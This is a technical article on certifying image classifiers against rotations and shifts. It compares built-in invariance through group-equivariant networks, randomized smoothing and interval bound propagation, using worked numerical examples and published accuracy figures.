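# Certifying classifiers against rotation and other geometric changes: built-in invariance, randomized smoothing and bound propagation

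## What a geometric robustness certificate states

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "truck" or "seven". Users usually expect the label to stay the same after a small change of viewpoint, such as a ten-degree tilt, but ordinary neural network training does not guarantee this. A geometric robustness certificate is a proof, or a statement that holds with a specified confidence, that no transformation in a given set (such as all rotations between −30° and 30°) changes the classifier's prediction on a particular image.

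Engineers can obtain such a certificate by building the symmetry into the network, so that it gives rotated inputs the same answer by construction. They can also use randomized smoothing, which replaces the network's single prediction with a majority vote over its predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. A third method, bound propagation, computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set of transformed images.

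### Attacks and certificates

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how much rotations reduce accuracy on two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in a thousand classes). They rotated each test image to 31 equally spaced angles between −30° and 30° and counted it as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every angle. Accuracy fell from 92.62% to 24.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.96% to 44.98% on ImageNet. With one random angle per image, it fell only to 75.36% and 67.90%, so a typical fooled image is misclassified at some angles but classified correctly at many others.

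Rotation pushes the corners of an image out of the frame, but this lost content does not explain the errors. When Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with a black border wide enough to keep all of it in view before transforming it, accuracy under the same search still fell from 91.81% to 12.44% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 23.81% on ImageNet. These figures are for networks of the late 2010s.

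The search over 31 angles is an attack, meaning a procedure that looks for failures. An attack can prove that a classifier fails but not that it is robust, because a better attack may find failures it missed. In the same experiments, with shifts of up to three pixels also allowed, an attack that followed the gradient of the network's loss for 200 steps left the CIFAR-10 classifier at 62.69% accuracy, while an exhaustive grid search left it at 2.80%. The gradient attack alone would therefore have overstated the classifier's robustness by about 60 points. Grid search can miss failures too. The angles at which a given ImageNet picture is misclassified are scattered over the range, so a network that is right at 10° and 12°, two neighbouring grid points, may be wrong at 11°.

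Attacks on pixel values have the same weakness. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that a standard gradient attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, failed to make the network misclassify. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a two.

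A certificate proves that no transformation in a given set causes a failure, rather than just searching for failures. If the set is finite, trying every member is enough. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) points out that this applies to shifts by whole pixels. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues) explains that enumeration cannot certify a range of angles because angles form a continuum. The proof must also cover the angles between those tested.

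*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact certification methods, which always determine whether a harmful change exists, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or give no answer. A conservative method may fail to certify a safe image, so the lack of a certificate does not mean that the image is vulnerable. When the paper was published, exact methods had not been scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, so most practical certifiers are conservative.

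### How a computer rotates an image

A digital image has brightness values only at grid points, and a 30° rotation moves almost none of those points onto other grid points. Software therefore starts from each pixel of the output image, computes the position it came from in the original, and reads off a value there.

Put the origin at the centre of the image, with u running to the right and v upwards. In an image W pixels wide and H high, the pixel in row i and column j (both counted from zero) sits at u = j − (W − 1)/2 and v = (H − 1)/2 − i, the convention of Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. For a counterclockwise rotation by θ, the output pixel at (u, v) comes from the source point

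u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ,  v′ = −u sin θ + v cos θ.

The source point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the usual remedy, takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it:

new value at (u, v) = Σ x(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − n|),

where x(m, n) is the original brightness at grid point (m, n) and the sum runs over the whole grid. Only the pixels less than one unit away in both directions get a positive weight.

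For example, suppose a 5 × 5 image with coordinates from −2 to 2 contains a vertical white line, with brightness 1 in the column u = 1 and 0 elsewhere. If the image is rotated by 30°, the output pixel at (1, 1) has its source point at u′ = 0.866 + 0.5 = 1.366 and v′ = −0.5 + 0.866 = 0.366. The surrounding pixels (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) receive the weights 0.402, 0.232, 0.232 and 0.134. Only (1, 0) and (1, 1) are white, so the pixel at (1, 1) changes from white to grey, with a brightness of 0.402 + 0.232 = 0.634.

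The corner pixels of the output come from points outside the original image. The pixel at (2, 2), for example, comes from (2.732, 0.732), which lies beyond the last column. Software must fill in the missing values, which is called padding. With black padding, this pixel gets the value 0. If the image is mirrored about its last column, the white line reappears on the far side and the pixel gets 0.732. Yang and colleagues use black by default and allow other choices, such as repeating the border pixels. Li and colleagues paint everything outside the largest centred circle black at every angle, so that no pixel's brightness jumps as the angle grows. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a network with one kind of padding and tested it with another, its accuracy dropped markedly.

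Because of interpolation, two successive rotations generally give a different image from a single rotation by the summed angle, which affects every method for certifying a range of angles. Rotating the example image by 15° twice gives the pixel at (1, 1) the value 0.649, whereas a single 30° rotation gives 0.634, because the second step averages values that are already averages. The error is larger when a rotation is undone, as rotating the image by 30° and then back changes the same pixel from 1 to 0.598. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) calls the difference between the successive rotations and the single one the interpolation error, and smoothing over angles requires a bound on it.

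A point cloud is a list of coordinates (x, y, z), such as a laser scanner produces. Rotating it only requires multiplying each point by a rotation matrix, with no resampling onto a grid as with an image. Up to rounding error, two rotations by 15° about the same axis equal one by 30°, and rotating back restores the original. Guarantees that rest on exact symmetry therefore apply to point clouds at any angle, but the pixel grid limits them on images.

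### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

Unlike other image rotations, quarter turns need neither interpolation nor padding, because a 90° turn maps a square pixel grid onto itself and only rearranges the pixel values. For example, if a 2 × 2 image has a, b in the top row and c, d in the bottom row, a counterclockwise quarter turn puts b, d in the top row and a, c in the bottom row.

Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a *group*, a set of transformations in which combining any two or reversing any one gives a member of the set. The *orbit* of an image is the set of images produced by applying every member of the group to it, here the image in its four orientations. An image that looks the same after a 90° or 180° turn has a smaller orbit, and the orbit of a plain grey square contains only the square itself.

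A function f is *invariant* under the group if turning the input leaves the output unchanged, so that f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x and every turn T. The average brightness of an image is invariant under quarter turns. A function is *equivariant* if turning the input by T changes the output by a known, corresponding transformation T′, so that f(Tx) = T′f(x). The position of the brightest pixel, if there is only one, is equivariant because a quarter turn of the image moves that position by a quarter turn about the centre. The brightness of the top left pixel is neither invariant nor equivariant.

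A classifier should be invariant to rotation because rotating a truck does not change its label. Its inner layers are better made equivariant, so that they preserve information about where things are and how they are oriented. Group-equivariant convolutional networks (G-CNNs) use equivariant layers throughout and discard the orientation only at the end. If a classifier is exactly invariant under a group, its prediction is the same across each image's orbit, the set of all versions of the image that the group can produce, so a certificate for that group requires no further computation.

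The rotations between −30° and 30° do not form a group, because two 20° rotations combine into a 40° rotation, which is outside the range. Rotations by arbitrary angles form a group when they act on points of the plane, but not when each is followed by interpolation on a pixel grid. In the example, rotating the image back did not restore the original. A guarantee for quarter turns therefore does not extend to the angles in between.

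### The size of pixel noise, and three accuracies

Many of the methods for producing certificates come from work on a different threat, in which an adversary adds a small number to each pixel value. These numbers form a vector δ, with brightness measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ size of δ is its largest entry, ignoring sign. The ℓ2 size is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to every value, whereas an ℓ2 limit allows larger changes if they are confined to fewer pixels. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 size of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so changing each by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit, gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74.

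Rotations are large by these measures. In the 5 × 5 example, the 30° turn changes the pixel at (0, 2) from black to white, which makes the ℓ∞ distance 1, the maximum. A certificate against pixel noise of any realistic size does not cover such a change, so geometric threats need their own certificates, stated in degrees.

Comparisons of certified classifiers include up to three percentages. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which the classifier's label is both correct and certified. The label must be correct because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless. *Empirical robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack.

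For the same classifier, inputs and threat, certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy, since no attack within the threat can break a valid certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with rotations of up to 10°, Li and colleagues certified 70.6%, and 76.4% were still classified correctly under their strongest attacks. The difference is 29 images (5.8%) that withstood the attacks but were not certified. Whether they are robust is unknown, since either the certifier was too conservative or the attacks were too weak. Comparing one method's certified accuracy with another's empirical accuracy therefore favours the method that was only tested with attacks.

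### Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise

In its basic form randomized smoothing certifies against pixel noise. Start from any classifier f, the base classifier. Define a new classifier g that, given an image x, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value many times over, asks f for a label each time, and returns the label that comes up most often. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p on such noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same answer on every image within the ℓ2 distance

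R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

An adversary who adds δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only that f returns the top class on a share p of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that do so, the worst case is the one that loses the most votes under the shift, and it has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. On the shifted cloud, this classifier still returns the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of δ. This probability exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be certified from the probabilities of f's answers alone.

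For example, let σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, the certified radius is 0.64. In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the top class, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls to 0.63. If the lower bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

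The certificate covers the vote g, not the base network f, so the deployed system has to run the vote too. Even when all 100,000 answers agree, the radius that can be certified at this confidence is only about 3.8σ. Certifying a large radius therefore requires a large σ, and that much noise obscures the image. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of clean images correctly with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

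To certify rotations, we could randomize the angle instead of the pixels. The same theorem would then give a radius in degrees if rotating an image twice were equivalent to rotating it once by the sum of the angles, but on a pixel grid this is only approximately true.

### Bounds on every output

Bound propagation computes limits on a network's possible outputs without changing the network. The simplest version gives each input a lower and an upper limit and carries these intervals through the network one layer at a time. For a layer that computes weighted sums, Gowal and colleagues pass the midpoint of each interval through the layer as usual and multiply the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. An increasing function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is applied to both limits.

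For example, suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and answers "seven" if h₂ − h₁ is positive. Let x₁ lie in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.4]. Then h₁ lies in [0.1, 0.5] and h₂ in [0.7, 1.1], so h₂ − h₁ is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. This bound certifies that the answer is "seven" for every permitted input. If the input intervals are doubled in width to [0.4, 0.8] and [0.1, 0.5], h₁ lies in [0, 0.7] and h₂ in [0.5, 1.3], and the lower bound on h₂ − h₁ drops to −0.2. The method can no longer certify the answer, although it is still "seven" for every permitted input because the true minimum of h₂ − h₁ is 0.2. The computed bound is too low because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which occur at different inputs.

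For rotations, each pixel's input interval is the range of values it takes over the angles being certified. Over all angles from 0° to 30°, the pixel at (1, 1) in the white-line image ranges over [0.634, 1] and the pixel at (0, 2) over [0, 1]. Treating these ranges as independent allows images that no rotation produces, such as one with 0.634 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 2). Verifiers therefore split the range of angles into pieces and verify each piece separately. Over the first degree alone, the pixel at (0, 2) stays within [0, 0.035]. The width of the pieces is called the interval size, and the certificate for the full range holds only if every piece passes. Another remedy, used by Balunović and colleagues, is to replace the constant limits with bounds that are linear in the angle.

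### The parts of a threat statement

"Robust to rotations of 30°" is not yet a claim that anyone could check. A usable version might read as follows.

> The classifier gives this 32 × 32 image the same label after any rotation about its centre by between −30° and 30°, followed by any change to the pixels with ℓ2 norm at most 0.05. The rotation uses bilinear interpolation, and pixels outside the largest centred circle are set to black. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

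This is close to a threat that Li and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10, though they also allowed brightness changes. It specifies the transformation, its range, the interpolation, the padding, the added noise and the kind of guarantee, and changing any of these changes the claim.

A certificate for rotation must also specify the centre. For an image of width W, Yang and colleagues rotate about the point (W − 1)/2, whereas the formula in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses W/2, half a pixel away. Padding can determine whether a proof works. Li and colleagues note that successive whole-pixel shifts add up under mirror padding but not under black padding, so their smoothing theorem directly covers only mirror padding. The certificate also applies to images that a program computes from a stored picture. A photograph taken with a tilted camera is a new recording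 of the scene and is not necessarily in the certified set.

Fischer and colleagues distinguish guarantees that start from the original image from those that start from the possibly rotated image the system receives. Many certificates leave this unspecified. For pixel noise the choice makes no difference, because if the received image lies within distance r of the original, the original lies within distance r of the received image. It matters for rotations with interpolation, because turning the received image back does not recover the original. Most geometric certifiers, including that of Balunović and colleagues, start from the original, so their results describe how a classifier would perform on test images under rotation but do not let a running system certify the image it receives.

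Finally, a guarantee may be deterministic or hold only with a stated confidence. Interval bounds are deterministic, so the certificate is true if the mathematics and the code are right. Smoothing certificates are based on samples, so each has a small chance of being false. If that chance is 0.1%, up to ten of every 10,000 certificates may be false on average. Yang and colleagues consider this inadequate for uses such as autonomous driving. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA on runway detection for landing aircraft, chose not to use smoothing for the same reason. However, the failure chance can be reduced with little loss of certified accuracy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found that certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed as they varied it.

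## Building exact rotation invariance into a network

An ordinary convolutional network detects local patterns by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products, and these sums form a new grid called the feature map. Because the network applies the same filter at every position, shifting the image shifts the feature map, apart from effects at the border. Rotating the image doesn't just rotate the feature map, because a filter for vertical edges responds weakly once a quarter turn has made those edges horizontal. The network therefore has to learn a second filter for the same pattern.

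*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) introduced the G-CNN, which applies every filter in four orientations and records which orientation produced each response. Its group, p4, consists of all combinations of quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts. The larger group p4m adds mirror reflections.

### How the layers work

The first layer of a G-CNN, called the lifting layer, slides four copies of each filter across the image, rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and outputs one feature map for each orientation. If the image is rotated 90° counterclockwise, the 90° copy lines up with the same pixel values as the 0° copy did before. The old 0° map therefore reappears in the 90° slot, rotated by 90°. The other maps also rotate and move up one slot, with the 270° map moving to the 0° slot.

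The later layers are group convolutions. Their input is a stack of four maps, so each of their filters has four slices, one per slot. Turning such a filter means turning every slice and moving it up one slot. The layer applies the filter in all four orientations and again outputs four maps. It can thus detect a combination of parts, such as a vertical edge meeting a horizontal one, whichever way the whole combination is turned. Write h for a slot together with a position, f(h) for the input value there, and ψ for the filter. The output at g, which is also a slot and a position, is

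[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(h) · ψ(g⁻¹h), summed over all h.

Here g⁻¹h is the location of h as measured from g. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) cites a theorem that a linear operation is equivariant if and only if it is a group convolution.

The ReLU acts on each value separately, so it preserves the pattern of turning and moving up. A bias also preserves it if all four maps in a stack share that bias. At the end, the network takes the largest value over the four slots at each position and averages the results over all positions. Ordinary layers can then turn these averages into class scores.

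Cohen and Welling also tried taking the maximum over orientations after every layer, which discards the relative orientation of an object's parts. This network had an error of 3.21% on rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned by random angles, compared with 2.28% for the network that pooled over orientations only at the end.

### A small image, worked through

This example uses a 3 × 3 image of the letter L, with rows 1 0 0, 1 0 0 and 1 1 0, and a 2 × 2 filter with weights +1 in its left column and −1 in its right column. The filter fits into the image at four positions. The maps below show the lifting layer's output after the ReLU, with a slash between the top and bottom rows.

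| Orientation of the filter | Original L | L after a counterclockwise quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 0 / 1 1 | 0 0 / 0 0 |
| 90° | 0 0 / 1 1 | 0 1 / 2 1 |
| 180° | 0 0 / 0 0 | 0 1 / 0 1 |
| 270° | 0 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 0 |

Each map in the middle column appears again in the right column, one row lower and turned by 90°. An ordinary network with only the unturned filter would average only the first row, so its output would fall from 1 to 0 when the letter turned.

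In this example, the second layer's group convolution adds each map to the map in the next slot, subtracts a bias of 1 and applies the ReLU. For the original L, this gives 1 0 / 1 1 in the 0° slot, 1 0 / 0 0 in the 270° slot and zeros elsewhere. Taking the largest value at each position across the slots gives 1 0 / 1 1, which averages 0.75. For the turned L, the same step gives 0 1 / 1 1, which also averages 0.75.

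### Why the output cannot change

The general proof takes one line. Let u be a quarter turn. The turned input has the value f(u⁻¹h) at h, so the layer's output at g becomes

Σ f(u⁻¹h) · ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σ f(h) · ψ(g⁻¹uh) = Σ f(h) · ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h) = [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g).

The first step replaces h by uh, which only reorders the terms of the sum. The right-hand side is the old output, turned by u. The same substitution works for the lifting layer, where h runs over pixels. By induction, the last stack of maps also turns with the image. Taking the maximum over the slots leaves a single map that turns with the image, and averaging over positions gives the same value for a map and its turned copy.

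This argument holds for any weights and any image, so it certifies every quarter turn of every image deterministically, with no computation per image. A running system can also apply the guarantee to the image it receives, even if that image has already been turned, because a further turn undoes a quarter turn exactly. The network makes the same prediction at all four orientations, whether right or wrong, so its certified accuracy for quarter turns equals its clean accuracy.

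Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that if a transformation preserves distances between images, as rearranging pixels does, the gap between two of an invariant network's class scores is equally sensitive to pixel changes for an image and all its transformed copies. A radius certified against pixel noise for one image therefore also holds for its copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

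For quarter turns alone, a G-CNN's practical gain is modest. Running an ordinary network on all four orientations of an image shows whether its prediction changes, and averaging its scores over the four makes it exactly invariant too. The G-CNN's advantage over checking is that its prediction is guaranteed to be the same in all four orientations.

### The angles in between

Among rotations between −30° and 30°, quarter-turn invariance covers only 0°, which leaves the image unchanged. This gap matters in practice, because Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotations of at most 10° still often fooled a G-CNN on CIFAR-10.

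Using more orientations can cover more angles in this range, but no finite number covers them all. Eight orientations, in steps of 45°, still cover only 0°. Twelve cover −30°, 0° and 30°, and 36 cover seven angles. Turning a filter by 30° also requires resampling it, just as turning an image does.

Steerable filters can be rotated by any angle, not just those on a fixed list. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, build each filter from ring-shaped patterns whose brightness varies around the ring as a sine or cosine wave. A formula gives the rotated wave, so in the continuous plane the network is equivariant to every rotation. But a computer must sample the waves on a pixel grid, and near the centre of a filter, where a ring crosses only a few pixels, a fast wave can look like a slower one and destroy the equivariance. Weiler and Cesa discard waves that are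 too fast for their ring, which reduces the error but does not remove it. They note that on a square grid only quarter turns, reflections and their combinations are exact.

In *REViT*, Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026) measured the difference on a vision transformer, which relates parts of an image to one another through an operation called attention. They averaged the absolute differences between the features of a turned image and the turned features of the original. On rotated MNIST, the average was 0.000015 for a network built for quarter turns, about what rounding would produce, and 0.018 for one built for steps of 45°. Ordinary transformers had errors of 0.31 and 0.44 in the same two tests. The 0.018 average is small, but it does not limit the error on the worst image, so it cannot serve as a certificate.

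Accuracy also stops improving as the groups get finer. Zaheer and colleagues reached 98.73% on rotated MNIST with four orientations, 98.92% with eight, 99.01% with twelve and 98.89% with sixteen.

### Cutting a verifier's work to a quarter circle

Quarter-turn invariance is more useful when combined with a method that certifies ranges of angles, such as bound propagation. The reduction below is derived from the rotation formula, not taken from a paper.

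Consider a square image, rotated about its exact centre with any fixed interpolation. To rotate it by 90° + β, software computes for each output pixel (u, v) the source point

u′ = −u sin β + v cos β,  v′ = −u cos β − v sin β.

A rotation by β alone uses the same source point for the output pixel (v, −u). The two images therefore contain the same pixel values, and a quarter turn maps one image to the other. In the earlier white-line example, the 30° rotation gave the pixel at (1, 1) a brightness of 0.634. A 120° rotation gives the pixel at (−1, 1) exactly the same brightness.

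Write R for rotation with interpolation, Q for the quarter turn that rearranges pixels, and f for a classifier with exact quarter-turn invariance. Then

f(R₉₀₊ᵦ x) = f(Q Rᵦ x) = f(Rᵦ x).

Every angle differs from some angle between −45° and 45° by a multiple of 90°, so a certificate for that range covers the full circle. With one-degree intervals, the verifier checks 90 of them instead of 360. The argument also holds for pixel noise added after the rotation, because a quarter turn rearranges the noise without changing its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

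The derivation holds for black, mirrored and repeated-border padding, since each fills in a value that depends only on the source point. It also holds with a black mask outside the largest centred circle, because a quarter turn leaves the mask unchanged. It fails for rotation about a point half a pixel off centre, because (v, −u) then no longer falls on the image's pixel grid.

The saving depends on the range. A certificate for ±60° needs 90 pieces instead of 120, while one for ±30° still needs all 60. Adding reflections does not halve the work again, because it extends an image's certificate to its mirror image without certifying any more rotations of the original. A network with eight orientations would not reduce the range to an eighth of the circle either, since a 45° turn does not map pixels exactly onto pixels.

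The larger network may also offset part of the saving. Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters in each layer to keep the number of weights constant. Each filter produces four maps, so the layer has twice as many intermediate values for a verifier to bound. If the verifier's running time grows in proportion, a fourfold saving on the full circle shrinks to about twofold.

### How networks lose their exact invariance

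The proof assumes the image lies on an infinite grid, where every rotated filter has a matching position. Real networks shrink their feature maps, often with a stride of 2, which evaluates a filter only at every other position. Software counts these positions from the top left corner, so they may not be symmetric about the center of the image.

Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, illustrate the problem with a 5 × 5 map and a 2 × 2 window that moves two pixels at a time. The window never reaches the last row or column. After a quarter turn, other values lie in the neglected row and column, so the layer computes its output from different data. For a map of width i, a window of width k and a stride of s, they prove that exact equivariance to quarter turns requires

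(i − k) mod s = 0

in every layer. In other words, the windows must fit the map with nothing left over.

For a 3 × 3 filter with stride 2, a width of 33 satisfies the condition but a width of 32 does not. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small G-CNN to tell one image from its own quarter turn, which an invariant network cannot do. The network separated the two perfectly at 32 × 32 pixels but not at all at 33 × 33. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images have standard widths of 32 and 224, which are even, so this common type of layer breaks the guarantee on both datasets. With 2 × 2 windows and stride 2, odd widths fail instead.

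Cohen and Welling's original G-CNN for rotated MNIST satisfies the condition, but Romero, Bekkers and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that the original CIFAR-10 architectures are only approximately equivariant.

Training can increase a network's equivariance error. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a quarter-turn version of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on ImageNet and found that the error in its last stage ended up higher than it had been with random weights. The error in the last layers also grew during training on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images labelled for tumours, in which orientation carries no information.

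They then compared ordinary, approximately invariant and exactly invariant networks with about the same number of weights. The table gives the percent accuracy on the original test images and the average accuracy over all four orientations of those images.

| Data | Ordinary, original | Approximate, original | Exact, original | Ordinary, four turns | Approximate, four turns | Exact, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
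| CIFAR-10 | 93.20 | 94.80 | 93.41 | 52.68 | 79.19 | 93.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.09 | 75.00 | 72.28 | 38.62 | 58.82 | 72.28 |
| ImageNet | 70.00 | 72.48 | 72.55 | 48.10 | 60.01 | 72.55 |
| Flowers102 | 82.18 | 86.28 | 86.65 | 68.78 | 83.32 | 86.65 |
| PatchCamelyon | 85.35 | 87.52 | 87.40 | 82.43 | 86.66 | 87.40 |

The exact network has the same accuracy in both tests, as the proof requires. The approximate network averages only about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the three rotated orientations. A certificate based on its architecture would be false for a large share of the images.

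Edixhoven and colleagues fix the network by changing the input size. Romero and colleagues evaluate the filters at every position, then shrink the feature map with a pooling layer. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses the feature map to choose which positions to keep, so that the chosen positions move with the content.

Strides also disturb invariance to shifts. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added averages over all positions to VGG-16, an older convolutional network. This reduced the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining sensitivity is periodic, vanishing when the shift is a multiple of the pooling window and returning in between.

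Several other design choices can break the symmetry:

- Padding that adds an extra row on one side only moves the centre of the map.
- An off-centre crop keeps different content after a turn, and a rectangular image does not even keep its shape.
- A dense layer that follows the feature maps without an average over positions gives each position its own weights.
- Many vision transformers add a code for the absolute position of each patch. Zaheer and colleagues do without such codes for this reason.

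A numerical test of invariance compares the trained network's class scores for real images at all four orientations. The images should be turned by rearranging their pixels, since a general rotation routine could add interpolation errors. The scores should differ only by about the size of rounding error. If the differences are larger, comparing f(Tx) with T′f(x) after each layer shows where the symmetry breaks. Passing this test on a sample of images does not prove invariance, so the width condition also needs checking for every layer with a stride. For angles between the quarter turns, Edixhoven and colleagues apply a circular black mask in both training and testing, so that the corners do not reveal the angle.

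### The effect on clean accuracy

Full rotation invariance is wrong for tasks where the label depends on orientation. For example, a 6 rotated by 180° becomes a 9, so a network that is exactly invariant to half turns must give both the same label. Its certificate would then guarantee an error on one of them.

On other tasks the constraint usually improves accuracy over an ordinary network with the same number of weights. Cohen and Welling reduced the error on rotated MNIST from 5.03% to 2.28%. On CIFAR-10, building quarter turns and reflections into a 44-layer network lowered the error from 9.45% to 6.46%. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce these CIFAR-10 figures but found a larger improvement, from 13.10% to 8.06%. Dumont and colleagues measured a drop from 8.9% to 6.1%.

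The original CIFAR-10 design is only approximately equivariant, so these gains do not show how much accuracy is lost by making invariance exact. Edixhoven and colleagues tested this and found that exact networks match or beat ordinary ones on all five datasets, but trail approximate ones by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. Most objects in these photographs are upright, which the approximate networks can exploit. On upright MNIST digits, where the network must distinguish a 6 from a 9, the exact network reached 97.69% and the ordinary one 98.47%.

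Recent transformers show the same advantage over ordinary networks. By building in invariance to quarter turns and reflections, Zaheer and colleagues raised accuracy from 89.2% to 92.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.4% to 90.75% on PatchCamelyon. On ImageNet, their network reached 79.27%, against 72.08% for an ordinary transformer. The ImageNet gap probably overstates the benefit, because they trained the ordinary transformer on rotated and flipped images, which is a harder task than recognising the upright photographs in the test set.

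Adding orientations to a network can increase its computation even when the number of weights stays the same. In a small model for 28 × 28 images, Zaheer and colleagues counted 29 million multiplications and additions without rotations, 116 million with four orientations and 233 million with eight. Edixhoven and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

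Other designs use the symmetry to save computation. *Quick ViTs* (2025) describes a large transformer, invariant to quarter turns and reflections, that matches its ordinary counterpart on classification and segmentation with 61% of the arithmetic operations. It also tests hybrids in which only the first blocks are equivariant, so that later blocks can use the fact that ImageNet photographs are upright. Weiler and Cesa likewise relax the symmetry in deeper layers, because edges occur in every orientation but whole objects seldom do. Such networks can be more accurate on upright photographs, but their predictions are no longer guaranteed to stay the same under quarter turns.

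## Testing equivariant networks with rotations, shifts and warps

A network that is exactly invariant to quarter turns may still change its prediction when an image is tilted by 10°. It might handle small tilts better than an ordinary network, though, because it applies each filter in several orientations. Researchers have tested this by attacking both kinds of network, but the results depend heavily on how the attack searches for failures and how the ordinary network was trained.

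### How to run a worst-case test

The main studies of equivariant networks follow, with variations, the protocol of Engstrom and colleagues. It rotates each image about its centre by up to 30° and then shifts it by up to about 10% of its width along each axis, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. It tests each image on a grid of 31 angles and five shifts per axis, which gives 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 transformed versions. On CIFAR-10, neighbouring grid points are 2° or 1.5 pixels apart.

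Write Tₖx for the k-th version of an image x with label y, and let 1[f(Tₖx) = y] equal 1 if the network f labels that version correctly and 0 otherwise. There are two ways to score the image:

worst case: the minimum of 1[f(Tₖx) = y] over all k

average: (1/775) · Σ 1[f(Tₖx) = y], summed over all k.

The mean of the worst-case scores over the test set is an empirical robust accuracy. The mean of the per-image average scores is the accuracy under a random transformation, which can be far higher. For example, a network that misclassifies exactly one of the 775 versions of every image has an average accuracy of 99.9% and a worst-case accuracy of zero.

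Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways of searching for failures. The table gives the accuracy (%) remaining after each search, for networks with standard training and those trained on randomly rotated and shifted images ("augmented").

| Search | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, augmented | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 92.62 | 90.02 | 75.96 | 65.96 |
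| One random transformation | 60.93 | 90.92 | 63.39 | 68.60 |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 62.69 | 85.92 | 63.12 | 66.05 |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 20.13 | 79.92 | 47.83 | 50.62 |
| Full grid | 2.80 | 58.92 | 31.42 | 32.90 |

In every column, ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did. The gradient attack did not lower the augmented ImageNet network's accuracy at all, while the grid search halved it. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's loss against angle and shift and found many low local peaks, where a search that only moves uphill gets stuck. On MNIST they also found large flat regions, where the search has no direction to follow.

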